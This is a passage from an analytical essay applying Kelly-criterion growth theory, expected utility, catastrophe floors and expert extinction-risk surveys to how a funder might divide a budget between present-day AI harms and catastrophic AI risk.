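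The two sides also disagree about an experiment in Copenhagen. Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) calls its result strong evidence that people adapt to the kind of gamble they face. When gains multiplied, participants chose as if their utility were roughly logarithmic, and when gains added up, they chose as if it were equal to their wealth. Doctor and colleagues, who examined a preliminary version, object that it is a mistake to analyse each choice as if it were the last, because participants chose 312 times but received money only at the end, based on ten of those rounds drawn at random. They add that multiplied outcomes are harder to work out, which might explain the extra caution. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only show how people choose, which doesn't establish how a funder should.

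Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes the harshest charge, that the programme has produced hardly any claims that could be proved wrong. He compares the two theories on one problem, how much to invest in stocks and how much in a safe asset. Write μ for the expected return on stocks, r for the safe return and σ for the volatility of stocks. The growth-maximizing share in stocks is

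(μ − r)/σ²

while expected utility, in its most common form, gives the same expression divided by γ, a number that measures the investor's risk aversion. The answers agree when γ is 1. With figures that Peters uses, an expected return of 10%, a safe return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the growth-maximizing share is 154%, so the investor should borrow to buy more stocks. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 77%.

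Toda's own example weakens his charge of "pseudoscience", because the formula is a testable prediction, as he admits. If everyone maximized growth and agreed about the market, everyone would hold the same share, but people's holdings differ widely. It would be fairer to call the theory false as a general description of investors. His second objection is more serious for a funder. People also earn and spend money during their lives, and he writes that the programme had not shown how to solve even a three-period problem with income and spending, which a competent doctoral student in economics could do. A safety budget is this kind of problem, because money spent this year isn't available next year.

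Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, see ergodicity economics as old-fashioned growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters, responded in the same issue with *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023). They write that Ford and Kay are wrong to think the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, because uncertainty is large where their model operates. They also say that the model has made different predictions from expected utility theory in laboratory experiments and has done better in at least one setting.

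If uncertainty remains large, though, some people will mind it more than others, so there needs to be a reason for a rule to give everyone the same answer. Ford objected similarly to using the theory in longtermist giving. He wrote that avoiding a paradox isn't enough and that donors still need a positive justification for the growth rule. He also found it odd to combine the rule with expected value in one ethical framework, since the two generally conflict.

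### One history and few draws

Peters is right that humanity can't pool its fate with copies of itself. This undermines the argument that successes will make up for failures, but it doesn't undermine expected utility, which never depended on such copies.

The lack of copies does matter to how a whole group grows. If everyone in a large population tosses their own coin and shares the results, the group grows by almost 5% a round. If one coin decides for everybody, sharing doesn't help and the group typically shrinks by 5% a round. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Larry Samuelson (not Paul) and Steiner find a related division. Maximizing growth is equivalent to maximizing utility when risks strike individuals separately, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when a risk strikes everyone together.

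A safety funder faces both kinds of risk. Most AI-assisted fraud hits people separately, so a society that compensates victims can spread the losses, and the average loss is a fair measure of the damage. A loss of control over advanced AI would hit everyone at once. A funder who wants society as a whole to grow therefore has a reason to give that risk more weight than its average loss alone would justify, even if the funder doesn't personally dislike risk. The same applies to present-day harms with a shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use.

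The growth argument also needs many repetitions. In the coin toss, the downward trend becomes as large as the typical random variation only after about 76 rounds. In a similar investment that Peters describes, chance dominates for roughly the first 75 units of time. Favourable bets can take even longer. With a 55% chance of winning an even-money bet, the Kelly bettor needs about 400 bets before the expected growth matches the typical random variation.

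Humanity is unlikely to face 400 independent decisions about AI that each carry a real chance of ruin, and it may face only a few. Lawson, whose paper sets out the assumptions behind the growth goal, acknowledges that "life is pre-asymptotic", meaning that people live before the long run arrives. A longer wait wouldn't help with extinction, because the Kelly criterion can't rank two bets that both risk it. Expected utility can rank them if extinction has a finite utility, and its consistency rules apply even to a single decision.

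### What each goal assumes

An invented example shows how much the goals can differ. A society chooses once among three AI policies. A permanent collapse would leave it with a value of 1.

| Policy | Value without collapse | Chance of collapse | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| Balanced | 130 | 3% | 126 |
| Fast | 200 | 20% | 160 |

The fast policy has the highest expected value, the balanced one has the highest expected logarithm, and the careful one has the lowest chance of ruin. Any of the three can maximize expected utility, depending on the utility function. Tom would choose the fast policy, Dick the balanced one and Harriet the careful one, and each would be consistent.

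A society that chooses just once can justify the fast policy by its expected value only if it believes that each extra unit of value counts as much as the last, however much already exists. A funder of many unrelated projects doesn't need that belief. Many altruists do hold it about lives, because they think the billionth person saved matters as much as the first. If they apply it consistently, they should accept the fast policy and its 20% chance of collapse.

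Growth is a reasonable goal when results compound, there are many rounds, and the decision-maker cares about the rate of growth. An endowment that reinvests its returns for a century comes close to meeting these conditions, but a grantmaker that spends a fixed sum each year doesn't. Lawson makes the last condition explicit by adding an "ergodicity axiom" to the usual consistency rules. Under this axiom, people rank prospects by long-run growth after a suitable transformation of wealth. The goal of growth is therefore an assumption, and having only one life isn't enough to establish it.

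Using expected utility requires fewer assumptions about the world but more judgment from the funder, who has to supply the utilities. For an AI budget, the funder must state how much worse a permanent collapse would be than a poorer society that survives, and how much present-day suffering would be as bad as that collapse. The funder can check mathematically whether these judgments are consistent, but has to defend them on moral grounds.

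Making survival the only goal requires the strongest premise, that no benefit can justify any increase in the chance of ruin. Such a funder would trade the careful policy for one with a 0.99% chance of collapse, even if life under the new policy were worth only 5 instead of 100. This breaks one of the consistency rules, the Archimedean axiom. As Lawson explains it, no prospect is so bad that adding a chance of it, however small, always makes an excellent prospect worse than one in between. A more moderate funder could set a maximum chance of ruin and choose the best policy below it, as Yokomatsu and Pflug do for government finances. With a limit of 2%, that would be the careful policy, and with 5%, the balanced one. The funder would still need a reason to choose one limit over the other.

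## Adjusting the bet when a loss cannot be undone

In the comparison of careful, balanced and fast AI policies, a permanent collapse left society with a value of 1. Dick, who maximizes the expected logarithm, preferred the balanced policy, but his choice depended on that value. He would switch to the fast policy if a collapse left more than about 17, and to the careful one if it left less than about 0.0003. If it left nothing, as extinction would, he couldn't choose among the three.

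### Why the logarithm fails at zero

The natural logarithm of a quantity falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. It is −2.3 at 0.1, −6.9 at 0.001 and minus infinity at zero. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) shows that, for coin bets, expected log growth therefore tends to minus infinity as the stake approaches all of the bettor's capital. A gambler can avoid this by staking less, but a safety funder may have no option that is free of extinction risk. In that case, as in Aaronson's comparison of AI with other threats, every option scores minus infinity, whether its risk is one in a billion or 50%.

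Other utility functions besides the logarithm have this problem. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that any chance of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity for everyone whose risk aversion is 1 or more. That includes Harriet, whose risk aversion is 2. Tom avoids the problem because his square-root utility is zero at zero consumption.

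One way to rank policies that risk extinction is to assume that the worst outcome leaves some tiny amount, then let that amount shrink towards zero. The policy with the lowest chance of extinction comes first, and everything else only breaks ties. Millner applies a similar limit to climate policy, in a case where extreme warming is likely enough to make welfare minus infinity at every level of spending. If this yields any policy, it is to spend all current consumption on cutting emissions. An infinite penalty is a form of fanaticism, and in practice it turns the Kelly criterion into the goal of maximising the chance of survival, whatever else must be given up.

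### The price of a floor

The practical repair is to give the worst outcome a positive residual value, written ρ, which is the share of value that remains afterwards. Suppose a society will have value V if there is no catastrophe and ρV if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is π. Then the expected logarithm is

(1 − π) ln V + π ln(ρV) = ln V − π ln(1/ρ)

and the expected value is

(1 − π)V + πρV = V × [1 − π(1 − ρ)]

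The logarithmic rule multiplies the chance of catastrophe by ln(1/ρ), while expected value multiplies it by 1 − ρ. If the residual value ρ is 0.01, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about as much as making society 4.7% better off for certain under the logarithmic rule, compared with about 1% under expected value.

An invented example shows how this affects a budget of 100 units. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%, present-day harms are certain to destroy 5% of society's value, and each doubling of spending on either problem removes the same share of its expected loss. As in the earlier AI scenarios, the best spending on each problem is then roughly proportional to its weighted loss.

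| Residual value ρ | Weight under expected value | Weight under the logarithm | Units for the catastrophe programme, expected value | Units for the catastrophe programme, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 17 | 48 |
| One in a million | Almost 1 | 13.8 | 17 | 73 |
| One in a trillion | Almost 1 | 27.6 | 17 | 85 |

The floor hardly matters under expected value, but under the logarithm changing it can more than double the catastrophe programme's share, even if the risks and projects stay the same. The weight grows by only 2.3 for each tenfold cut in ρ, so a funder doesn't need a precise figure. But nobody can observe whether a near-total loss would leave a millionth or a trillionth of today's value, and the allocations under those two assumptions differ by 12 units of the budget.

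Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that expected utility gives catastrophes either too much weight or too little. With plausible risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation even when its probability is negligible, which they call tyranny. With low risk aversion, its influence vanishes as its probability goes to zero. They call this negligence and also consider it unethical. A floor replaces tyranny with negligence, which seems like an improvement because it is hard to see why a funder should keep paying to prevent something whose probability is approaching zero.

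Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) instead propose a criterion for risks such as asteroid collisions that amounts to maximizing expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome. The criterion could help a government decide on food stocks or backup power, but it gives no guidance when every available policy leaves some chance of extinction.

### Where a floor could come from

Economists can estimate the floor from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If utility is logarithmic and death has a utility of zero, life today must then have a utility of about 6. Utility would fall to zero if consumption fell to e^(−6) of today's level, which is about 0.25%, or roughly $100 a year. In effect, Jones's calculation treats extinction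 as equivalent to everyone living on $100 a year.

The floor has a large effect on the answer. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the weight on extinction is below 10, because at 10 the expected loss (1% times 10) equals the 10% gain. The weight starts at 6 and rises with the logarithm of consumption, since a richer society has more to lose. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three.

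With a floor of 1% of today's consumption instead of 0.25%, society would use the AI for 54 years under the same rule and accept a 42% risk. With a floor below about one 22,000th of today's consumption, the starting weight would already exceed 10 and society would never switch the AI on. So two people who agree on the growth rate, the risk and logarithmic utility could still disagree about whether to use the technology at all. The result also depends on the choice of utility function. With Harriet's utility function and the same value of life, Jones finds an acceptable risk of only 4%.

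Payments to avoid individual deaths are also weak evidence about extinction. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to carry on even if the job proves fatal. The implied floor of $100 a year therefore leaves out what people would pay to keep humanity going, and is probably too high for this purpose.

Millner prefers to add a constant to consumption before applying the utility function, so that zero consumption gets a finite score. For the logarithm, a constant equal to 1% of today's consumption has almost the same effect as a residual value of 0.01. In an example with a very heavy-tailed risk and high risk aversion, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 times today's consumption changes the value of a small, certain amount of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the results become fairly stable, but only because the utility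 function then gives the worst case little extra weight. With the logarithm, a constant equal to today's consumption makes losing everything only about 1.4 times as bad, relative to small losses, as it is under expected value.

Millner also points out that with any lower limit on utility, sufficiently unlikely events don't affect the choice between two policies. This is only partly reassuring, because how unlikely they must be depends on the limit. In the budget example, a 1% chance of catastrophe mattered a great deal at every lower limit in the table.

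Asking the public might not settle the matter. Millner shows that even if every citizen's utility has a lower limit, the social average may not have one, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. Under the logarithmic rule, a government that averaged its citizens' weights would get an infinite result if a single person insisted that ρ is zero.

### What to take the logarithm of

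A funder could measure a civilization by its consumption, its population or the value of its future, and a catastrophe that reduces one of these measures almost to zero may not change another. The table gives the logarithmic weight on each of four hypothetical catastrophes, assuming a long future.

| Catastrophe | Logarithm of consumption per person | Logarithm of population | Logarithm of future value |
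|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 90% of people, the survivors are as rich as before, and the population eventually recovers | 0 | 2.3 | Near 0 |
| An economic collapse cuts consumption by 90%, nobody dies, and the economy eventually recovers | 2.3 | 0 | Near 0 |
| A permanent dictatorship destroys 90% of the value of the future but leaves population and consumption unchanged | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Extinction | Infinite without a floor | Infinite without a floor | Infinite without a floor |

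A funder who takes the logarithm of population would spend on pandemic defences and nothing on preventing a bloodless dictatorship, while one who takes the logarithm of future value would do nearly the opposite. Ruin, defined as a loss from which humanity could never recover, fits future value best. But future value is also the hardest to estimate, and it requires the most guesswork about how much would remain after a catastrophe.

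The case for using the logarithm of population rests on an intuition that ordinary cost-benefit models leave out. Many people feel that a 10% chance of extinction is much worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that his model counts the two the same, because each person faces the same risk of dying. Losing a tenth of the population for certain lowers the logarithm by 0.105, while a 10% chance of a loss that leaves one person in a million lowers its expected value by 1.38, about 13 times as much.

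The logarithm of population gives strange results near zero, though. A disaster that left one survivor out of eight billion people would have a weight of 22.8, and the death of that last survivor would then add an infinite amount. A single survivor couldn't rebuild humanity, so a sensible floor would be at least the smallest population that could.

Multiplying by population has the opposite effect. Millner observes that consumption can't sensibly fall to zero while the population stays the same. If total welfare is the number of people times the logarithm of their consumption, and population and consumption shrink towards zero together, total welfare tends to zero instead of minus infinity. Extinction then counts as the absence of people, a finite loss equal to the value of the good lives that would otherwise have followed.

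### The logarithm of population in a growth model

A fuller version of Jones's model adds up the utility of everyone alive, now and later, and gives less weight to later years. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI speed up population growth, which Jones had allowed only through lower mortality. AI might also raise birth rates or create digital minds that count as people. In this version, the lowest acceptable chance of survival falls linearly as population growth rises, until it reaches zero. Fast enough growth would justify accepting almost certain extinction, and a society that faced several such decisions would be very unlikely to survive.

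To prevent this, harsimony replaces population with its logarithm, describing the result as essentially the Kelly criterion applied to population. Faster growth then still justifies more risk, but never certain extinction. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* gives these acceptable risks of extinction:

| Version of the model | Acceptable one-off risk |
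|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| AI also raises population growth | 52% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% |
| A more cautious function of population | 8% |

A rule meant to avoid ruin accepts more than a one-in-three chance of it because harsimony takes the logarithm only in futures where humanity survives. Extinction keeps its score of zero from Jones's model, even though the logarithm of a population of zero is minus infinity. Zero is the logarithm of 1, so the model treats extinction as if one unit of population were left, and the answer depends on the size of that unit.

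A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose AI affects nothing but population growth, and society discounts the future at a rate r, so that value is proportional to

ln(N₀)/r + n/r²

where N₀ is today's population and n is its growth rate. Take r as 3% and let AI raise n from 1% to 2%. If the model counts individual people, N₀ is eight billion and the acceptable risk of extinction is 1.4%. If it counts in billions, N₀ is 8 and the acceptable risk is 12%. If it treats today's whole population as one unit, as harsimony does to simplify the algebra, N₀ is 1 and the acceptable risk is 50%.

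Changing units is harmless when it shifts every outcome's score by the same amount. Here it shifts every score except extinction's, which stays at zero, so the choice of unit sets a hidden floor, the population that scores the same as extinction. That floor is one survivor when counting people and a billion, about an eighth of today's population, when counting billions. If the unit is today's population, extinction scores no worse than a moment of the present. This objection does not rule out taking the logarithm of population, but anyone who does so has to state the floor openly.

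### Betting near a threshold

So far, catastrophe has been modelled as a single event with a fixed probability. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, society instead declines gradually towards an absorbing boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, work out how this changes the best bet.

The bettor starts with wealth W₀ and chooses a fraction f of current wealth to stake in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + fb and a loss multiplies it by 1 − fa, where b and a are the gain and loss per unit staked. If wealth falls to a threshold L or below, betting stops for good and the bettor is left with a smaller amount S. In the main example, L is 100 and S is 10. The bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, as in the standard Kelly problem, and the model adds only the threshold.

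The mathematics becomes simpler if wealth moves continuously instead of in separate rounds. Rearranging the paper's first lemma gives

expected log of final wealth = ln W₀ + m × A − P × ln(L/S)

where m is the growth rate of log wealth while the bettor is still playing, A is the expected time in play, and P is the chance of hitting the threshold before the end. Hitting it therefore costs the bettor twice, through the drop from L to S and through the growth that can no longer happen.

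From this, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake is strictly below the Kelly stake whenever the bettor could reach the threshold in the time available. The growth rate m peaks at the Kelly stake, so a slightly smaller stake barely reduces growth. Because it also lengthens the expected time in play and lowers the chance of hitting the threshold, it must be an improvement. A stake above Kelly reduces growth, shortens the expected time in play and raises the chance of hitting the threshold.

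Staking less than the Kelly amount can make a bettor much safer. On an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. For a bettor who starts with 2.7 times the threshold and plays for a very long time, the best stake is 6.8%. By the paper's formulas, this smaller stake lowers the chance of ever hitting the threshold from 37% to about 14%, while reducing the growth rate by only about a tenth. The best stake rises to 8.3% for a bettor who starts with 7.4 times the threshold, and a bettor who starts far above the threshold can almost ignore it.

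Anyone who saw the stakes but not the threshold would probably misread them. A logarithmic bettor who stakes 5.6%, the best stake for the first bettor over 200 rounds, looks like someone with a risk aversion of 1.8, close to Harriet's. Zhang and colleagues stress that their model stays within expected utility theory. They argue that caution can come from a person's position instead of their tastes.

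A longer game doesn't always call for a smaller stake, even though it gives the bettor more chances to hit the threshold. For the bettor who starts with 2.7 times the threshold and would keep a tenth of it after crossing, the formula gives a best stake of about 9% over 10 rounds, 6.2% over 50 and 5.6% over 200, but 6.8% over an unlimited number. Over a very long game, the single drop from L to S becomes trivial beside the growth the bettor could still achieve, so the size of S stops mattering and the best stake rises again, though never to the Kelly level. If the drop is shallow enough that L/S is less than W₀/L, the stake instead approaches its long-run level from above. This condition doesn't depend on how good or how volatile the bet is.

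When bets are placed in separate rounds, the result can reverse. Suppose the threshold is 100, a bettor who crosses it keeps 90, and current wealth is 105. With a stake of 22%, one loss would cut wealth to about 82, but the bettor would keep 90 because wealth had crossed the threshold. This limit on losses encourages the bettor to stake more than Kelly recommends. In the cases they tested, Zhang and colleagues find this only when wealth is close to the threshold and the amount kept is at least nine tenths of the threshold. It can't happen when wealth moves continuously, because the bettor then reaches the threshold exactly and always loses money by dropping from there to the amount kept.

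### What carries over to AI

The link between caution and distance from the threshold applies fairly well to societies. A society with weak institutions and thin reserves should accept less risk from AI than a resilient one, even if both want the same things and expect the same benefits. Work on present-day harms that rebuilds trust or secures power grids therefore makes collapse less likely and, by moving society away from the threshold, also lets it take on more of the risk that comes with useful technology.

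Lost growth matters too. A permanent catastrophe takes away what a society has and also what it would have gained, so its weight is closer to

ln(1/ρ) + growth rate × remaining time

With growth of 2% a year over a century, the second term adds 2, which raises the weight at a residual value ρ of 0.1 from 2.3 to 4.3. Over a thousand years it would add 20, and whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.01 would matter little. A funder with a long horizon can therefore worry less about the value of ρ, but only by assuming how long growth would have continued, which is equally uncertain.

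The theorem doesn't cover extinction, because it requires S to be above zero. If S were zero, any stake that might reach the threshold would score minus infinity, so the bettor should stake nothing, which is the original problem again. Distance from the threshold, like an insurer's reserve, also doesn't protect against a terminal loss. The model leaves out the value of waiting to learn more, because the bettor chooses one stake at the start and never revises it.

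The reversal probably applies better to AI companies than to humanity. Companies release new models one at a time, so a single failure could cause far more damage than a company can pay for. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, and other people bear the rest, so a developer close to failure may gain from a gamble that would not be worthwhile if it bore the full loss. Humanity as a whole cannot pass its losses to anyone else. Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with limited liability too literally, since their model has no creditors or victims. If regulators required developers to insure against harm to others, developers would have to account for more of the damage in their decisions and would have less incentive to gamble.

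## Working with probabilities nobody knows

The formulas for ruin, the Kelly stake and betting near a threshold take the odds as known, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. Estimates from well-informed people range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. A funder needs to know how much damage a wrong estimate would do before choosing one.

### What a wrong probability costs

Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor who believes an even-money bet wins 55% of the time stakes 10% of capital. If the true chance is 52%, the best stake is only 4%, and a bettor who stakes 10% loses about 0.1% a round. After 1,000 rounds, a starting capital of 100 typically shrinks to about 36, even though the bet is favourable. Staking 5%, half the Kelly stake for the mistaken estimate, would typically turn 100 into about 212.

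| True chance of winning | Growth per round at a 10% stake | Growth at a 5% stake | Growth at the best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50% | −0.13% | 0 |
| 52% | −0.10% | 0.075% | 0.080% |
| 55% | 0.50% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| 58% | 1.10% | 0.68% | 1.29% |

A three-point error does so much harm because the stake depends on the edge, the small difference between the chances of winning and losing. The bettor thinks the edge is 10% when it is 4%, so the stake is two and a half times the right size. Growth falls to zero at about twice the right stake. Someone who stakes half the Kelly amount can overestimate the edge roughly fourfold before growth turns negative. This is the usual argument for fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends.

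Uncertainty about the chance of winning, p, does not by itself give a Kelly bettor a reason to stake less. Expected log growth is linear in p, so errors in the two directions cancel out. For example, if the true chance is equally likely to be 52% or 58%, a 10% stake gives average growth of 0.50%, the same as if the bettor knew the chance was 55%, and a 5% stake gives lower growth.

Bettors usually overestimate their chances on the bets they choose, because they choose the bets with the highest estimates, which are also the ones they have most likely overestimated. If a bettor examines 20 bets that each win 52% of the time, estimates each chance with a standard error of two percentage points, and takes the bet that looks best, the estimate for that bet will on average be nearly 56%. The bettor can eventually discover the mistake, but it takes around 1,100 bets to distinguish a three-point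 difference clearly from luck.

### Whether caution means spending less

A cautious bettor stakes less, but a safety funder who is unsure how likely a catastrophe is may have reason to spend more on preventing it.

In the budget example from the discussion of residual value, present-day harms are certain to destroy 5% of society's value, a catastrophe would destroy practically all of it, and the funder maximizes expected value. Suppose each doubling of spending on either problem removes 5% of its expected loss. At the example's 1% chance of catastrophe, the best division gives the catastrophe programme 17 of the 100 units. At a 25% chance, it gives the programme 83. A funder who plans for 1% when the true chance is 25% loses about 2.3% of society's value compared with the best division. A funder who plans for 25% when the true chance is 1% loses less than 0.5%. Underspending on a large risk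 is the worse error because there is more loss to prevent.

If the two figures, 1% and 25%, are equally likely, the funder should use their average, 13%, and give the catastrophe programme 72 units. A funder who instead chose their geometric mean, 5%, as a "typical" value would give it only 50. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can therefore raise spending even if the funder has no special dislike of risk.

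The lesson from betting does apply to uncertainty about whether the programme works. A funder chooses the grant proposals that look most effective, just as a bettor chooses the bets that look best, and so will tend to overestimate what they achieve. If control research removes only 1% of the expected loss per doubling instead of 5%, the programme's share at a 13% risk falls from 72 units to 34. A funder who wants to correct for optimism should therefore start with the claimed effects of grants in both programmes. Audits and fraud prevention have an advantage here because someone can check later whether they worked.

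A cautious government deciding whether to allow riskier AI systems would, like a cautious gambler, expose less to loss, as Aaronson's critics urged.

### The estimates that exist

The largest surveys are of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 2024 round reached 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

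The 2023 round had 2,778 participants (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a nearly identically worded question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The median therefore seems to have at least doubled in a year. But the survey used several versions of the extinction question, so differences in wording could explain part of the rise.

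Average estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked the audience beforehand, the mean estimate was 50.5%. People who attend a talk about extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the same may be true of people who make a career of preventing it.

Individual estimates vary even more. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, gave 10% to 20%. In September the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. The Jerusalem Post, in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for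 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The table shows how much the budget example would spend under some of these estimates.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Units for the catastrophe programme |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Less than 1 |
| 2023 survey, median | 5% | 50 |
| 2023 survey, mean | 16.2% | 76 |
| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% | 91 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 95 |

In this example, changing the probability from 0.01% to 5% reallocates half the budget, while changing it from 50% to near-certainty has little effect. A funder therefore gains more from finding out whether the risk is negligible than from refining an estimate that is already high.

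The table also treats estimates of different things as comparable. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, which at a constant hazard rate is about 0.16% a year. A 10% chance within ten years is a smaller total, but it works out to about 1.05% a year, nearly seven times as high.

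Estimates for lesser catastrophes need even more care. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary by Noetel, one of the team, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. With practical countermeasures, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. But "catastrophic" here included a financial loss above $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American annual output, so most such events would fall far short of ruin.

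The question's format may also have raised the estimates. MIT FutureTech explains that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and the highest average in Scribner's chart of the results is 21.5%. The ratings varied between risks, so the experts weren't simply spreading their points evenly, but the format probably moved some answers towards 20%. A funder can learn more from the ranking of the risks than from the percentages.

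### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026) makes this her main objection in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She argues that a figure like 10% makes the claim sound scientific and authoritative, although no data support it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against relying on such estimates in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, but for rare events it is almost impossible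 to find out whose judgment is good. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 10%. A safe decade would favour the first by odds of only 1.1 to 1, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base burdensome restrictions on these figures.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should build resilience by preferring measures that help under many different views of the future, such as stronger defences and institutions and better information about how AI fails. They oppose measures that make sense under only one view and do harm under others. One example is confining powerful AI to a few companies, which they argue would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems with shared weaknesses.

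One reply is that a funder can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In the budget example, giving the catastrophe programme 20 units is best only if the chance of catastrophe is 1.25%, and giving it 5 units is best only if the chance is about 0.26%. Someone who chose either split for other reasons still acts as if they believed the probability that would justify it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that nobody knows an objective probability, but that the judgments of people who know the systems still help set priorities.

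This reply shows that a decision needs some weighting, but it doesn't improve the available figures. The reply is also stronger against a funder than against a government, because a foundation can act on its own best guess with its own money, whereas a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine.

Resilience also has a gap, because it helps only with losses that society survives. The ruin model showed that no reserve helps with a terminal claim. Anyone who relies mainly on resilience is therefore judging that the worst AI failures will probably be survivable or give warning first. That may well be right. The argument for funding resilience first doesn't depend on this judgment about probability, since resilience is useful either way, but the argument for spending nothing on control research does.

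### Losses nobody has imagined

Even a perfect forecaster could only give probabilities for events that someone had thought of. Carpenter and colleagues start from this limit and sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who rely on records count only the first kind. Carpenter and colleagues follow Taleb in calling this the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

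An invented example shows how much the historical record can understate average harm. Suppose familiar AI problems cause 1 unit of harm a year on average. A second kind of event, which people have imagined, occurs once in 50 years and causes 100 units, adding 2 a year. A third kind, which nobody has imagined, occurs once in 200 years and causes 400 units, adding another 2. The true average is 5 units a year. But there is a 78% chance that neither of the rarer kinds occurs in the first ten years, in which case an analyst who looks only at the record reports an average of 1.

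Carpenter and colleagues extend the insurer's compound Poisson process to a Lévy process. For each category of risk k, the running total is

X_k(t) = α_k t + σ_k w(t) − J_k(t)

The first term is a steady trend, the second is ordinary random fluctuation, and J_k(t) is the sum of all sudden catastrophic losses up to time t. Separating these losses from everyday variation lets analysts study catastrophes without modelling everything else. They can also study categories such as biological attacks and power failures in parallel and then add them. The sum is simplest to work with if the categories are independent, but they are not independent in Kasirzadeh's story of blackouts, market crashes and unrest.

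The paper proposes a routine in which one group writes scenarios and another uses them to estimate how often the jumps come and how large they are. The routine is based on an American programme that backs terrorism insurance, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but the scenario described the explosive, the wind and the affected districts in enough detail for the insurers to make an estimate.

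For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as one in which an attacker uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Experienced underwriters would estimate the event's probability and cost, and revise their earlier estimates after real events. The agency would combine and publish the results, then write the next story. Each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. In the invented example, stories that already covered the second kind of event would raise the estimate from 1 to 3, and another round covering half of the third kind would raise it to 4.

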